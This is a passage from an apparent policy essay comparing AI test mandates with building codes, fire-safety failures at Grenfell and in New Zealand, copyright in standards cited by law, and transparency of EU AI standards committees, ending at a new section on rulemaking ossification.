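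A water supplier that picks the cheapest approved method does no harm, because the EPA has established that the alternatives are equally effective. Without such evidence for AI protocols, a list of approved ones would let a developer pick whichever one its model would pass. For tests of dangerous capabilities, a regulator might therefore do better to require one common protocol and let developers use others in addition to it, but not in its place.

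The toxicity tests suggest that a regulator can check whether a test gives consistent results even when there is no true value to compare them with. Several independent laboratories could run the same protocol on the same AI model and see whether their results are similar. Agreement would make the test fairer to developers and harder to challenge in court, although all the laboratories could still be measuring the wrong thing. Few outside laboratories have enough access to frontier models to take part in such a study, and the EPA's study took so long that an AI test would probably have been obsolete by the end.

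When a common protocol needs replacing, the regulator could borrow the idea of a conversion factor from the change of solvents and run the old and new editions on the same set of models. If models that score about 40% on the old edition score about 31% on the new one (invented figures), a pass mark of 31% would keep the law roughly as strict as before. The conversion might fail for a new kind of model, just as results from 13 wastewaters could not show what would happen at every factory. The regulator would also have to make the comparison before the old edition saturated.

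## Building law: model codes and performance requirements

In American building law, states, counties and cities decide separately when to accept a new edition of a technical standard, and some are many years behind. The EPA and the FDA each make that decision for the whole country. Building law has used both precise rules and open standards. American codes mostly prescribe materials, dimensions and methods. New Zealand switched in 1991 to requirements about results, and England combines broad requirements with detailed official guidance. Serious failures in New Zealand and England led to long investigations.

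### Private codes on a three-year cycle

A model code is a full set of building rules that a private organisation writes for governments to adopt. The International Code Council (ICC) publishes the main American ones, including the International Building Code and a separate code for houses. A model code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, often with changes. Publishers have gone to court over who may copy the text of adopted codes.

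The ICC issues a new edition of its codes every three years. PHCPPros' *The International Code Council's New Code Development Process* gives the schedule for the 2027 edition: two committee hearings on one group of codes in 2024, two on another group in 2025, and a joint hearing on public comments in 2026. Government representatives then voted online. The National Association of Home Builders' *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) reports that the association's staff testified at every stage and that its members sat on most of the drafting committees.

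States and localities have authority over building codes, as the Congressional Research Service's *Building Resilience* explains. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) can pay them to adopt recent codes and can require such codes in reconstruction it funds. FEMA counts a community as hazard-resistant if it has adopted either of the two latest editions of a model code without weakening the provisions on natural hazards. A new edition comes out every three years, so a code can be almost six years old and still count.

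Even so, most hazard-prone jurisdictions don't meet this test. In early 2025, 35% of them, with 55% of the population, met it, according to FEMA's *Building Code Adoption Tracking* page. By the third quarter the figures were 21% and 38%, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Fact Sheets Released*. These figures can fall without any community weakening its code, because when a new edition enters the count, every place still on what is now the third-latest edition stops qualifying. The two sources may also cover different jurisdictions.

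FEMA's *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking* (2025) gives examples from the Midwest. Missouri has no statewide building code. Kansas applies the 2006 edition of the International Building Code to places that haven't adopted their own code, although its state projects follow the 2018 edition. Nebraska also uses the 2018 edition but has deleted a provision on flood-resistant plumbing.

This lag does less harm in building than it would in AI testing. A staircase that meets the 2006 code is about as safe as it was in 2006, because people and gravity haven't changed, but many AI benchmarks stop being useful much sooner than a building code does.

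### Legislatures that freeze the code

Some states have deliberately stopped updates. In August 2023 North Carolina's legislature overrode the governor's veto of a law that blocks the state's Building Code Council from updating key sections of the code until 2031. Boraks (2023) reports in *North Carolina lawmakers override veto of bill that delays building code updates* that some parts of the code dated from 2009. The state's home builders had pushed for the law after the council spent two years considering an update.

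The builders claimed that the proposed changes would add $20,400 to the cost of an average house, a figure from a survey of eight builders. A federal laboratory estimated $4,763 to $6,057 and expected lower energy bills to repay this within a few years, according to WUNC's *How the home building industry got a bill to delay new energy efficiency standards in NC* (2023). The governor warned that the freeze could cost the state millions of dollars in federal grants for protection against hurricanes and floods. In 2025 the legislature delayed a further edition, due that July. That edition now takes effect a year after the State Fire Marshal certifies that two conditions are met, one of which is that the code is published and on sale, according to Construction Owners' *North Carolina Delays Building Code Overhaul to 2026*.

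Under California's freeze, which runs from 1 October 2025 to 1 June 2031, the California Building Standards Commission (2026) must reject most local changes to residential standards, and state agencies can't adopt new ones unless an exception applies. NAHB's *California Tackles Housing Costs with Building Code Freeze, Permitting Reforms* (2025) attributes the freeze to the state's housing costs and slow rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. By one local count, the authorities had issued fewer than 100 rebuilding permits for more than 1,200 applications. The exceptions include emergency standards and wildfire measures, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). California also let its 2025 edition go ahead first, according to CALBO, which represents building officials. Builders start from a fairly recent code, but most changes in the 2027 model codes probably won't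 reach new homes in California before mid-2031.

The builders reasonably argue that stable rules save money, because designers, builders and inspectors have to relearn part of the code with every edition. But a freeze for a fixed number of years also blocks updates worth far more than they cost, unless they fit an exception. Opponents can keep precise rules from being updated because each update is a separate decision. If an AI law named one edition of a test protocol and models learned to pass it easily, developers would have a reason to lobby for keeping it. An open duty has no edition to freeze, although a legislature can postpone the whole duty, as Colorado did.

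### Approving what the code doesn't mention

A precise building code can still allow new technology. The International Building Code lets a local official approve a material, design or method that the code doesn't prescribe. The official has to find that the alternative complies with the code's intent and is at least equivalent in strength, fire resistance, durability, safety and other qualities to what the code prescribes.

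The applicant has the burden of proof. Suppose the code requires a wall to resist fire for an hour and lists several designs that do, but an architect wants to use a new timber panel. The architect might submit a laboratory report showing that the panel lasted 70 minutes in a furnace. The official doesn't have to prove that the panel is dangerous, and can refuse it if the laboratory tested a thicker panel or left out the joints. If the evidence is too weak, the official can demand more tests at no cost to the public. An official who refuses has to give written reasons.

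This arrangement puts the burden on the party that knows most about the product and gains from the change. The EU's common specifications for AI would do the same. But small firms may be unable to pay for the tests, and approval in one town doesn't bind an official in the next. An official with little expertise may also have to take the applicant's laboratory report on trust. For a test of dangerous capabilities, neither side would have a measure as simple as the number of minutes a product lasts in a furnace.

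### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced prescriptive rules with a performance-based code, which came into force in January 1993. A performance requirement is an open standard that specifies a result, such as walls that keep out water that could damage the building, and lets the designer choose the method. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the purpose was to help the economy by making it easier for the building sector to innovate and be efficient.

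Designers who didn't want to prove that their own method worked could follow an official "acceptable solution". A columnist in the trade magazine Building Today points out that, for the outside of a building, the original document had only nominal coverage of three types of wall cladding and nothing effective on windows. The drafters assumed that architects would work out the rest from the performance requirements.

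Many of the new houses soon began to rot. The NZ Herald lists as causes untreated timber frames, claddings accredited abroad that performed badly in New Zealand's weather, designs that managed water poorly, and builders unused to the materials. Water got behind the cladding and couldn't drain away, so the frame stayed wet.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. The British magazine *Building* reported that 89,000 leaky homes were built between 1992 and 2002, a quarter of all new homes. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that put the financial liability at NZ$11.3 billion, about 6% of the country's annual output. The highest estimates reached $33 billion, on the assumption that 110,000 homes would each cost $300,000 to repair or replace.

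The people who should have caught the defects often missed them. The 1991 Act let private certifiers compete with local councils to check plans and inspect sites, so a builder could look for a certifier who asked few questions. Councils did badly too. The national Building Industry Authority had judged North Shore City Council's inspection processes satisfactory in 1995, and the council later sued it for negligence. Mondaq's *The BIA and leaky buildings* (2012) reports that a divided Supreme Court ended such claims, leaving the authority with little or no legal liability.

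*Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* criticises the weak feedback from local authorities and the lack of clear accountability for identifying and analysing failures. If ten councils each saw five rotting houses, each might blame a careless builder, whereas someone who saw all 50 might notice that they had the same cladding. Mumford explores whether treating the new regime as an experiment would have given an early warning.

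In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the American political scientist Peter May analysed the crisis as a failure of accountability. A prescriptive code holds builders accountable for following instructions, while a performance code gives them more discretion, so someone has to hold them accountable for results. May argued that New Zealand gave builders this discretion without holding them sufficiently accountable. Results were also slow to appear, and the company that developed a house had often closed by the time the frame had rotted.

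Zuccollo and Hensen report that earlier reviews blamed the performance-based law itself. In the official investigation, which Laxon excerpts, Don Hunn called the Act a product of the laissez-faire philosophy of its time. The *Building Today* columnist replies that not one leaky building complied with the performance code. That is true almost by definition, because any wall that lets in damaging water breaches a code that requires walls to keep it out. The difficulty was detecting the breach before people moved in. A duty to "test adequately" could fail in the same way if everyone agreed only after a disaster that the testing had been inadequate.

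Precise documents also contributed to the crisis. Untreated pine became common in wall frames after New Zealand's standards body revised its timber standard in 1995 to allow it. Since the crisis, the country has kept its performance code but abolished the Building Industry Authority and the system of private certifiers. It also wrote a much more detailed acceptable solution for walls, which uses a score based on factors such as wind, height and eave width to determine whether the cladding needs a drained cavity behind it.

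### Guidance, tests and certificates at Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in combustible insulation and aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a flammable plastic.

English building regulations set an open standard for external walls, which must "adequately resist the spread of fire" given the building's height, use and position. The government's Approved Document B describes ways to meet this standard. Builders don't have to follow the document, and following it doesn't guarantee compliance with the regulations, but it can count in their favour in a dispute.

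The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found serious faults in this guidance. The guidance accepted panels for tall buildings if they had a Class 0 rating, which came from small-scale tests that poorly predicted how a complete wall would burn. In a large test in 2001, panels with a polyethylene core burned violently, but the government kept the result confidential and did not tighten the guidance. Class 0 was transparent in Diver's sense, since anyone could look up a panel's rating, but it did not keep dangerous panels off tall buildings.

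Many professionals also treated the guidance as if it were the law. The Inquiry recommended that every section carry a warning that following it will not necessarily satisfy the regulations, according to the housing ministry's progress report, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (MHCLG, 2026).

The Inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the manufacturers. Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, passed a large-scale fire test in 2014 with fire-resistant boards at critical points in the test wall, and then didn't mention the boards in its marketing. The Inquiry judged that the Building Research Establishment, whose laboratory ran the test, was complicit. Kingspan, another insulation maker, relied for years on a 2005 test of a wall that didn't represent the ones its customers were building. Arconic, which made the panels, found that they performed much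 worse when folded into the box shape later used at Grenfell, but withheld those results from the body that certified the panels.

An AI developer could copy Celotex by testing a model with safeguards that it then leaves out of the released version. It could copy Arconic by showing an auditor only the favourable test runs. A precise test protocol would make it easier to define the first tactic as a violation, but someone would still have to compare the tested model with the released one.

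The certifier, the British Board of Agrément, was supposed to provide that kind of scrutiny. The Inquiry concluded that the Board had failed to manage the conflict between attracting customers and being rigorous. The Inquiry also criticised UKAS, which accredits certifiers, for not scrutinising them closely enough.

Building inspectors had similar conflicts of interest. England opened inspection to private competition in 1984. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up on the Inquiry's recommendation, quotes the Inquiry's finding that private inspectors had a commercial incentive to win and keep clients, and that competition put council departments under similar pressure. At Grenfell, the inspectors worked for the council, which also owned the building.

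### What England has changed

In 2018 England banned combustible materials from the external walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall, which added a precise rule to the open requirement. The Building Safety Act 2022 then created a Building Safety Regulator, which approves and inspects work on higher-risk buildings, and required all building inspectors to register. The regulator reviews the definition of a higher-risk building at least once a year. In its first review, published in December 2025, it found too little evidence to change the definition. AI laws could require a similar annual review of their compute thresholds.

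Much of the rest is unfinished. By late February 2026, the government had completed 12 of the 61 recommendations it was tracking, including four of the 28 on the construction industry. It planned to consult on a new version of Approved Document B that summer. Designing Buildings' *Chief Construction and Scientific Adviser* (2026) records that on 6 October the government announced the appointment of an independent adviser on construction.

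The Inquiry wanted a public regulator to certify construction products itself and to receive each product's full testing history. The government accepted both ideas only in principle. It instead proposes to license testing and certification bodies, much as some AI proposals would license private evaluators, and has also proposed public test facilities. The main legislation is due between 2027 and 2029. Access to the full testing history might have exposed Arconic's bad results, which licensing alone would not necessarily have done.

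The panel on building inspection concluded that builders should not choose their own regulator. In the long run it wants fewer, larger public bodies to make regulatory decisions, but for now it would let builders say which regulator they prefer. The UK government's *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026) accepts the panel's diagnosis and promises further analysis. The government had yet to give its full response as of 20 October, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Sewers* (2026).

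Stronger public checking has been slow. Loc (2026) reports in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* that the Building Safety Regulator was taking 33 weeks to process approvals in October 2026, and that the number of residential blocks being monitored for possible cladding repairs had risen by 12% since January, to 4,697. These delays may leave people living behind dangerous cladding. For a new AI model, a 33-week wait could last longer than the model stays competitive.

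### Is the open standard to blame?

New Zealand replaced precise rules with open standards and its houses rotted, so it is tempting to conclude that open standards fail. A rival explanation is that private verification fails under either form when nobody checks it. The failures in New Zealand and England involved requirements of both kinds:

| Failure | Requirement | Who could have caught it | What went wrong |
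|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky walls in New Zealand | Open: keep out damaging water | Councils and private certifiers | Weak inspection and poor feedback |
| Panels accepted as Class 0 | Precise: a rating from small-scale tests | The government | It kept a bad result confidential |
| Celotex's insulation test | Precise: a large-scale fire test | The laboratory | It was complicit |
| Grenfell's finished walls | Open: adequately resist fire | The council's inspectors | A conflict of interest and too little scrutiny |

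British Columbia had its own leaky-building crisis in the 1980s and 1990s, while Canada's model code was still largely prescriptive. Repairs cost billions of dollars. The case is further evidence against blaming performance requirements for leaky buildings.

The rival explanation fits better, but it overstates the importance of checkers being private. New Zealand's councils missed leaky walls, and public inspectors approved the work at Grenfell. Like the private checkers, these public checkers lacked expertise, depended on the people they were checking, or had no one reviewing their work. Moving AI evaluation into a government agency would not be enough if the agency had few experts or its leaders wanted a national champion to succeed.

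The form of the law still matters, because compliance with an open standard is harder to check. An inspector can check for a 20-millimetre cavity with a ruler, but judging whether an unfamiliar wall will stay dry for decades requires understanding the materials, the climate and the quality of the work. New Zealand therefore made inspection harder while opening it to competition that could make it less thorough. A legislature with few qualified AI evaluators faces the same danger if it enacts an open testing duty and leaves the checking to firms that developers choose and pay.

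Most builders are small firms that can't each study the physics of a wall, whereas the few developers of frontier models employ specialists who can interpret an open standard. New Zealand's experience is therefore a stronger warning for laws on hiring tools, which also cover many firms, than for laws on frontier models.

Building materials also change slowly enough that a detailed rule can stay useful for many years. New Zealand could study its failed walls and write a better acceptable solution, because the next decade's houses would be exposed to the same rain. AI tests may not stay useful long enough to be corrected this way.

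Investigators can open a rotten wall, find where the water came in and look for the same fault in other houses. AI regulators could look for discrimination in a similar way, by comparing rejected applicants across many employers. They can also run a better test on an old model if the developer has kept a copy, which is easier than cutting into a wall. But New Zealand had thousands of damp houses to learn from before the full cost was known, and a catastrophic misuse of AI might come without a series of smaller failures first.

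## Who owns, reads and writes the text

A standards body normally keeps the copyright in a document after a law cites it, and many of these bodies sell copies to fund their work. People may therefore have to buy a test protocol to find out what the law requires. The price hardly matters to a frontier developer. If Virology Protocol 1 and the four other documents it relied on cost $200 each (invented figures), the full set would cost $1,000, far less than running the test. But the price may deter a small charity, or a rejected job applicant who wants to check whether an audit used the required method.

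Copyright also limits what readers can do with the text. Without permission, a university might be unable to post the whole protocol online with comments on its weaknesses, and a software firm might be unable to build it into a testing tool.

### Copying the law in the United States

American courts have moved towards letting people copy privately written law, though on different grounds. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), Peter Veeck had posted the building codes of two small Texas towns, which had both adopted a private model code. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that the code entered the public domain as the towns' law once they enacted it. The judges left open who may copy an outside standard that a law only refers to, such as a test protocol. A commentary on Currier's copyright blog interprets the ruling more broadly,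 as holding that standards lose their copyright when a law incorporates them.

The D.C. Circuit relied instead on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission. ASTM and other standards bodies had sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that posts legal texts online. In 2018 the court sent the case back for more fact-finding, and in 2023 it ruled for the non-profit. The court held that fair use protects the non-commercial publication of standards incorporated into law, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*. The standards bodies kept their copyright but couldn't use it to stop such publication.

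In April 2024 UpCodes, a for-profit start-up with a searchable library of building codes, posted ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium without a licence. The 2018 International Building Code cites all ten, and Philadelphia has adopted that code, so the standards indirectly became law there. ASTM sued and asked the court to make UpCodes take them down while the case continued. The trial court refused, and on 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, upheld the refusal.

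The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarises how the Third Circuit applied the four factors that judges weigh in a fair-use case. The purpose of the copying favoured UpCodes, because ASTM publishes standards to improve industry practice, whereas UpCodes publishes them to show people what the law is. The nature of the work also favoured UpCodes, because technical standards are factual. UpCodes had copied entire documents, including non-mandatory notes and appendices, but the court thought readers might need these to understand the binding parts.

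The fourth factor, harm to the market, is still unresolved. LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards* (2026) reports that ASTM earns roughly 70% of its revenue from selling standards. But ASTM had already replaced nine of the ten standards at issue with newer editions, which UpCodes had not posted, and the court had no figures on how much of the revenue came from standards that are law. ASTM can still produce evidence of lost sales as the case proceeds. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications*, which gives the rights-holders' view, argues that the court confused UpCodes' stated mission with the purpose of the copying.

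If a regulator incorporated the 2027 edition of Virology Protocol 1, a website that then posted it would have a good fair-use defence under these two rulings. The defence would be weaker for documents that developers only have to consider, such as the standards mentioned in California's SB 53, because the website couldn't so easily argue that it was publishing the law.

Congress could settle the matter by statute. Four senators from both parties reintroduced the Pro Codes Act on 19 March 2026. Its sponsors say a standard would keep its copyright after a law cites it if people can read it free on a public website, according to IPWatchdog's *As ‘Pro Codes Act’ is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats* (2026). Earlier versions failed in several Congresses. The U.S. Senate's *Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes Act of 2026* (2026) went to the Judiciary Committee, and LegisTrack's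 *Pro Codes Act* lists the House version, introduced in June 2025, as in committee. Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

Standards bodies disagree about the bill. Robertson (2026), in *US House bill on code standard copyrights divides industry*, describes a contentious House hearing in April at which some speakers said the bill would secure the future of their business and others said it would give away their work. ASME (2026), which represents mechanical engineers and writes standards for them, took the second view. The bill would guarantee readers a free official copy, but would probably make it harder for anyone else to publish a copy.

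### Free access in the European Union

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result through the law on public access to official documents. *Is It Really All About the Money?* recounts that in 2018 Public.Resource.Org and another campaign group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards cited under EU laws on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of CEN, the standards body that held the copyright. A lower EU court backed the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling and found an overriding public interest in disclosure, as Euronews (2024) reported. The Court relied on its earlier view in *James Elliott* that harmonised standards are part of EU law.

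The Court left the copyright in harmonised standards in place. Its Advocate General, who gives the Court an independent opinion, had proposed excluding these standards from protection altogether, but Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* points out that the Court didn't follow this advice. Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for constitutional lawyers, noted that the ruling left it unclear whether the Commission must publish the standards or only provide them on request.

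In December 2024 the international bodies ISO and IEC sued to annul a Commission decision of 27 September that granted access to some of the standards they own. In the notice of the suit, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argue that the Commission should have consulted them, should have asked separately whether the public interest in harmonised standards extends to international ones, and should have considered the effect on international relations.

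In April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a cigarette case that weakens the argument about international standards. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit and refers to ISO methods for measuring them. The Court's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) explains that a Dutch anti-smoking foundation believed filter cigarettes exceeded the limits in actual use. A Rotterdam court had agreed that the ISO method takes too little account of how smokers obstruct part of the filter.

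The Court of Justice held that the foundation must have free access to the ISO methods and that the EU must pay for it. But all the parties had seen the official text, so the foundation could not rely on a different method to get the cigarettes withdrawn.

This case is the closest to a testing mandate with a public pass mark and a private protocol. Under the same approach, a group that thought Virology Protocol 1 missed a serious danger could read all of it but could not use a better test to have a model withdrawn. Free access would help the group find the fault and campaign for a new edition, but the protocol's authors and whoever adopted it would still decide whether to revise it.

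CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and stressed that it does not affect copyright. The Court's requirement that the EU pay serves their interests better than a ruling that nobody owns the text would.

### Who should pay for the text

American legal scholars had been arguing about access to the law for years before most of these rulings. In *Private Control over Access to the Law* (2014), Nina Mendelson argues that law must be free to read. Her reasons include that laws are read by the people they protect as well as the firms they bind, and that people can't hold an agency to account for a rule they can't see.

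The cigarette case supports the first premise, since it was a health charity that needed the measuring method. Few members of the public could follow a protocol for virology tests, but a union, a newspaper or a university department can read it for them, and these are the readers most likely to want several countries' protocols at once. The premise about accountability is harder to apply to test tasks, which may have to stay secret to remain useful. It is much stronger for the scoring method and the pass mark, where secrecy protects much less.

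In *Private Standards Organizations and Public Law* (2013), Peter Strauss was troubled that people had to buy a private document to learn which colours the federal workplace-safety agency required on caution signs. He would let agencies keep citing such documents, but only as guidance unless the public can read them for free. The regulation would state the duty, and the document would describe one accepted way to meet it.

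This assumes that people can ignore guidance, which may not be true in practice, as the example of ASTM's standard for contaminated land suggests. Harmonised standards in the EU are also optional, but the Court of Justice still found an overriding public interest in access to them. A company needs to know what a document contains before it can sensibly decide to depart from it. Strauss's proposal would protect a developer that has a better test, but free access would still be necessary.

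Emily Bremer makes a more cautious proposal in *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age* (2013). She would have agencies negotiate public access with each standards body, for example for a free copy that people can read online but not print. Sales of the standards pay for drafting them, so an agency that gave the text away could end up with fewer or worse standards.

ASTM's 70% shows that sales can matter a great deal to a standards body. It doesn't show how much money free access to the law would cost. If the editions that laws cite brought in a tenth of ASTM's sales, losing all of that income would cost it 7% of its revenue. If they brought in half, the loss would be 35%. (Both shares are invented, and the Third Circuit had no better ones.)

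Evidence from Europe is reassuring so far. KAN's *The end of the “paywall” for standards?* reports that only about one in seven of the European standards that CEN and CENELEC were responsible for in early 2026 were harmonised (3,614 of 24,982). DIN, the German standards body, offers 446 of the harmonised ones free and has not yet seen any financial harm, which its managing director for sales attributes partly to a narrow reading of the 2024 judgment. DIN lets people read the text on screen but charges for downloads and printing, which is close to what Bremer recommends. Its experience therefore can't show what would happen if anyone could copy the files.

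Standards bodies can also find other income, though each source creates its own problem:

- Slovenia decided to pay for free access to harmonised standards out of taxes, which makes the standards body depend on a ministry's budget.
- The British, French and Spanish bodies earn much of their money from services such as certification and training. DIN has stayed out of certification to protect its role as a neutral moderator, a concern that Grenfell's certifiers make easy to understand.
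- DIN also lets ministries and industry associations sponsor free access to a standard. A sponsor that pays for distribution may not influence the content, but it can affect which standards people actually read.

Bremer's premise is weak for tests of frontier models because sales would not cover the cost of developing the tests. If a protocol costs $8 million to develop, as in the earlier calculation, and sells for $200, the publisher needs 40,000 buyers. Sales to six frontier developers would bring in $1,200. Auditors, universities and competitors would also buy copies, but hardly enough. Governments, charities or the developers themselves would have to fund the work whether or not the text was free, and public funding would be a strong reason to publish it free from the start. A general standard for managing AI has many more potential buyers, so the argument about sales deserves more attention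 there.

### Who sits on the European committee

Free access to a finished standard doesn't reveal who chose what it measures. That choice is unusually important for AI because, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, nobody had used harmonised standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights before the AI Act. Writing such standards can involve political questions, such as how large a difference between groups the law should tolerate in hiring software.

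JTC 21, which drafts the European AI standards, does not publish a list of its members' employers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the European Commission about this. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cites the committee's code of conduct and the World Trade Organization's principle of transparency. But unless the speaker consents, that code bars participants from revealing who said anything that isn't in the official minutes, which outsiders can't read.

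In July 2025 the group took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group claimed that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and to make consultants name their clients.

The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it held no official statistics on the committee's membership. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission did cite a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil-society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

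That result is evidence against the claim of industry dominance, but not strong evidence. The answers are on a platform that requires a password, and an "independent" could be a consultant with industry clients. Much also depends on who replied. Suppose that 60 of 150 experts answered and 32 of them, or 53%, came from outside industry. If two-thirds of the other 90 worked for companies, outsiders would make up only 41% of the whole committee. (These numbers are invented.)

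A headcount also says little about influence, which depends on who has time to draft text and attend meetings. The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work of every kind. On average they receive these amounts each year:

| Organisation | Represents | EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
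| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Seems mainly to monitor the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

These positions carry influence, especially the one SBS holds. But a half-time specialist in each of five working groups, at €60,000 a year per post (again an invented figure), would cost €300,000 a year, which is most of what ETUC receives for standards on all subjects. A large AI company could easily afford that. The Commission found in its June 2025 evaluation of the EU's standardisation regulation that EU grants offset most of these groups' costs, but that the groups still struggled with long procedures, the expense of taking part and a shortage of people who understand standards.

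### The Ombudswoman's request

Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudswoman, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and would review their work meaningfully before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added several suggestions. Her office announced the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

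The Commission argued that the 2024 judgment covers only standards already cited in the Official Journal, because drafts and minutes have no legal effect. It added that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In April, Anjinho pointed out in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

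The Commission is probably right about what the Court decided, but its position means that people gain a right to read the standard only once it is hard to change. They can comment earlier, during a public enquiry on the finished draft. By then, however, the committee has settled on what to measure, and commenters can't see which options it rejected or who opposed them.

### The case for letting industry write

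The best argument for industry's place on the committee is that AI developers know things nobody else does. Without them, the committee might write a test that no company could run, or one that missed the ways models fail. Companies are also the main users of the standards. The Commission rejects applying the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, because those rules would exclude every provider of AI systems.

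That is a good reason not to copy the whole set of rules, but affiliations could still be published, since a developer's employee can take part and also say who pays them. The Commission's remaining worry is that disclosure would affect the standards bodies' business model. CEN doesn't sell lists of names and employers, so publishing one could hardly reduce sales, although it might make some experts less willing to speak frankly.

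Procedure does limit what one company can do. After the public enquiry, national standards bodies vote on the draft. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. Once the Commission has cited a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it. In the United States, OMB's conditions on balance and appeals serve a similar purpose.

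These checks are better at catching a standard that contradicts the law than one that is merely lenient. The Commission says it can't interfere with technical content that satisfies the legal requirements. If the AI Act requires "accuracy" and the committee picks whichever of two defensible measures companies find easier to pass, officials may have no grounds for rejecting it. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional package of measures" that October to speed up the AI standards, and the pressure to finish could also make it harder for groups with few staff to keep up.

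### Are the alternatives less private?

When an agency writes its own test protocol, the text is free to read and the agency takes public responsibility for it. American agencies generally have to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to the important ones, and a court can set the rule aside. But an agency with few experts will get much of its information from the companies it regulates, so private interests may shape the rule's substance at least as much as they would a committee's. Still, the comments leave a public record. If a developer persuaded the agency to raise a pass mark from 30% to 40%, other people could often find the request and the agency's reasons.

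When a law sets an open duty and each developer fills in the details, anyone can easily read the resulting text, but the developer alone writes it. California requires developers to publish their frameworks, so nobody has to buy one. A developer doesn't need a committee's consensus on its framework, and consumer groups and rivals have no vote. Developers have less control over what Europe's duty to follow the state of the art means, because independent experts drafted the code that spells it out.

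| Source of the content | Author | Free to read? | Who has to deal with objections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own rule | Officials | Yes | The agency |
| Private standard in a US regulation | A standards committee | Often, but the law is unsettled | The committee for the text, the agency for its adoption |
| EU harmonised standard | A standards committee | Yes, once the Commission cites it | The committee, before publication |
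| Framework under California's SB 53 | The developer | Yes, apart from redactions | Nobody |

Replacing private standards with an open duty wouldn't necessarily return control to the public. In California, a company can write a weak test into its own framework. To get the same test adopted by JTC 21, it would have to persuade national delegations, satisfy the Commission's reviewers and respond to comments from ANEC's experts.

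## How fast each kind of law can be updated

Any test protocol will eventually need replacing, whoever writes it. American legal scholars have argued since the early 1990s that agencies find replacing rules so burdensome that they leave old ones in place. The scholars call this problem ossification. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) traces the term to E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, who used it at a conference in 1990.

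### Why agencies leave old rules alone

American agencies usually make rules by notice and comment, which means they publish a proposal, invite comments and then issue a final rule with reasons. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that extra procedures, compulsory analyses and outside review had made this process so burdensome that agencies were looking for ways to avoid it.

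Scholars blame slow rulemaking mostly on the courts. Since the early 1970s, judges have taken what they call a "hard look" at new rules. An agency has to explain its choice in detail, consider alternatives and justify any departure from its past decisions. A regulator replacing a test protocol would therefore have to explain why the protocol it once defended is no longer good enough. Presidents also added White House review, and Congress required agencies to analyze the paperwork a rule creates and its effects on small firms.

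Each of these steps can catch a bad rule before it binds anyone, but the agency has to pay for them again with every revision. Losing in court adds to the cost. In the earlier calculation with six frontier developers, a $2 million update paid for itself in eight months. If courts struck down half of all updates and the agency had to start again each time, a successful update would cost $4 million on average and take 16 months to pay for itself.

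An agency that loses court cases over its rules may turn to other ways of regulating. Yackee and Yackee cite research on the federal car-safety agency, which lost six of 12 court cases about its rules but only one about a recall. It largely stopped writing rules in advance and relied on recalls instead. An AI regulator in the same position might wait for incidents, which is a poor substitute for testing if a developer has already published a model's weights.

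### Eight years for a workplace rule

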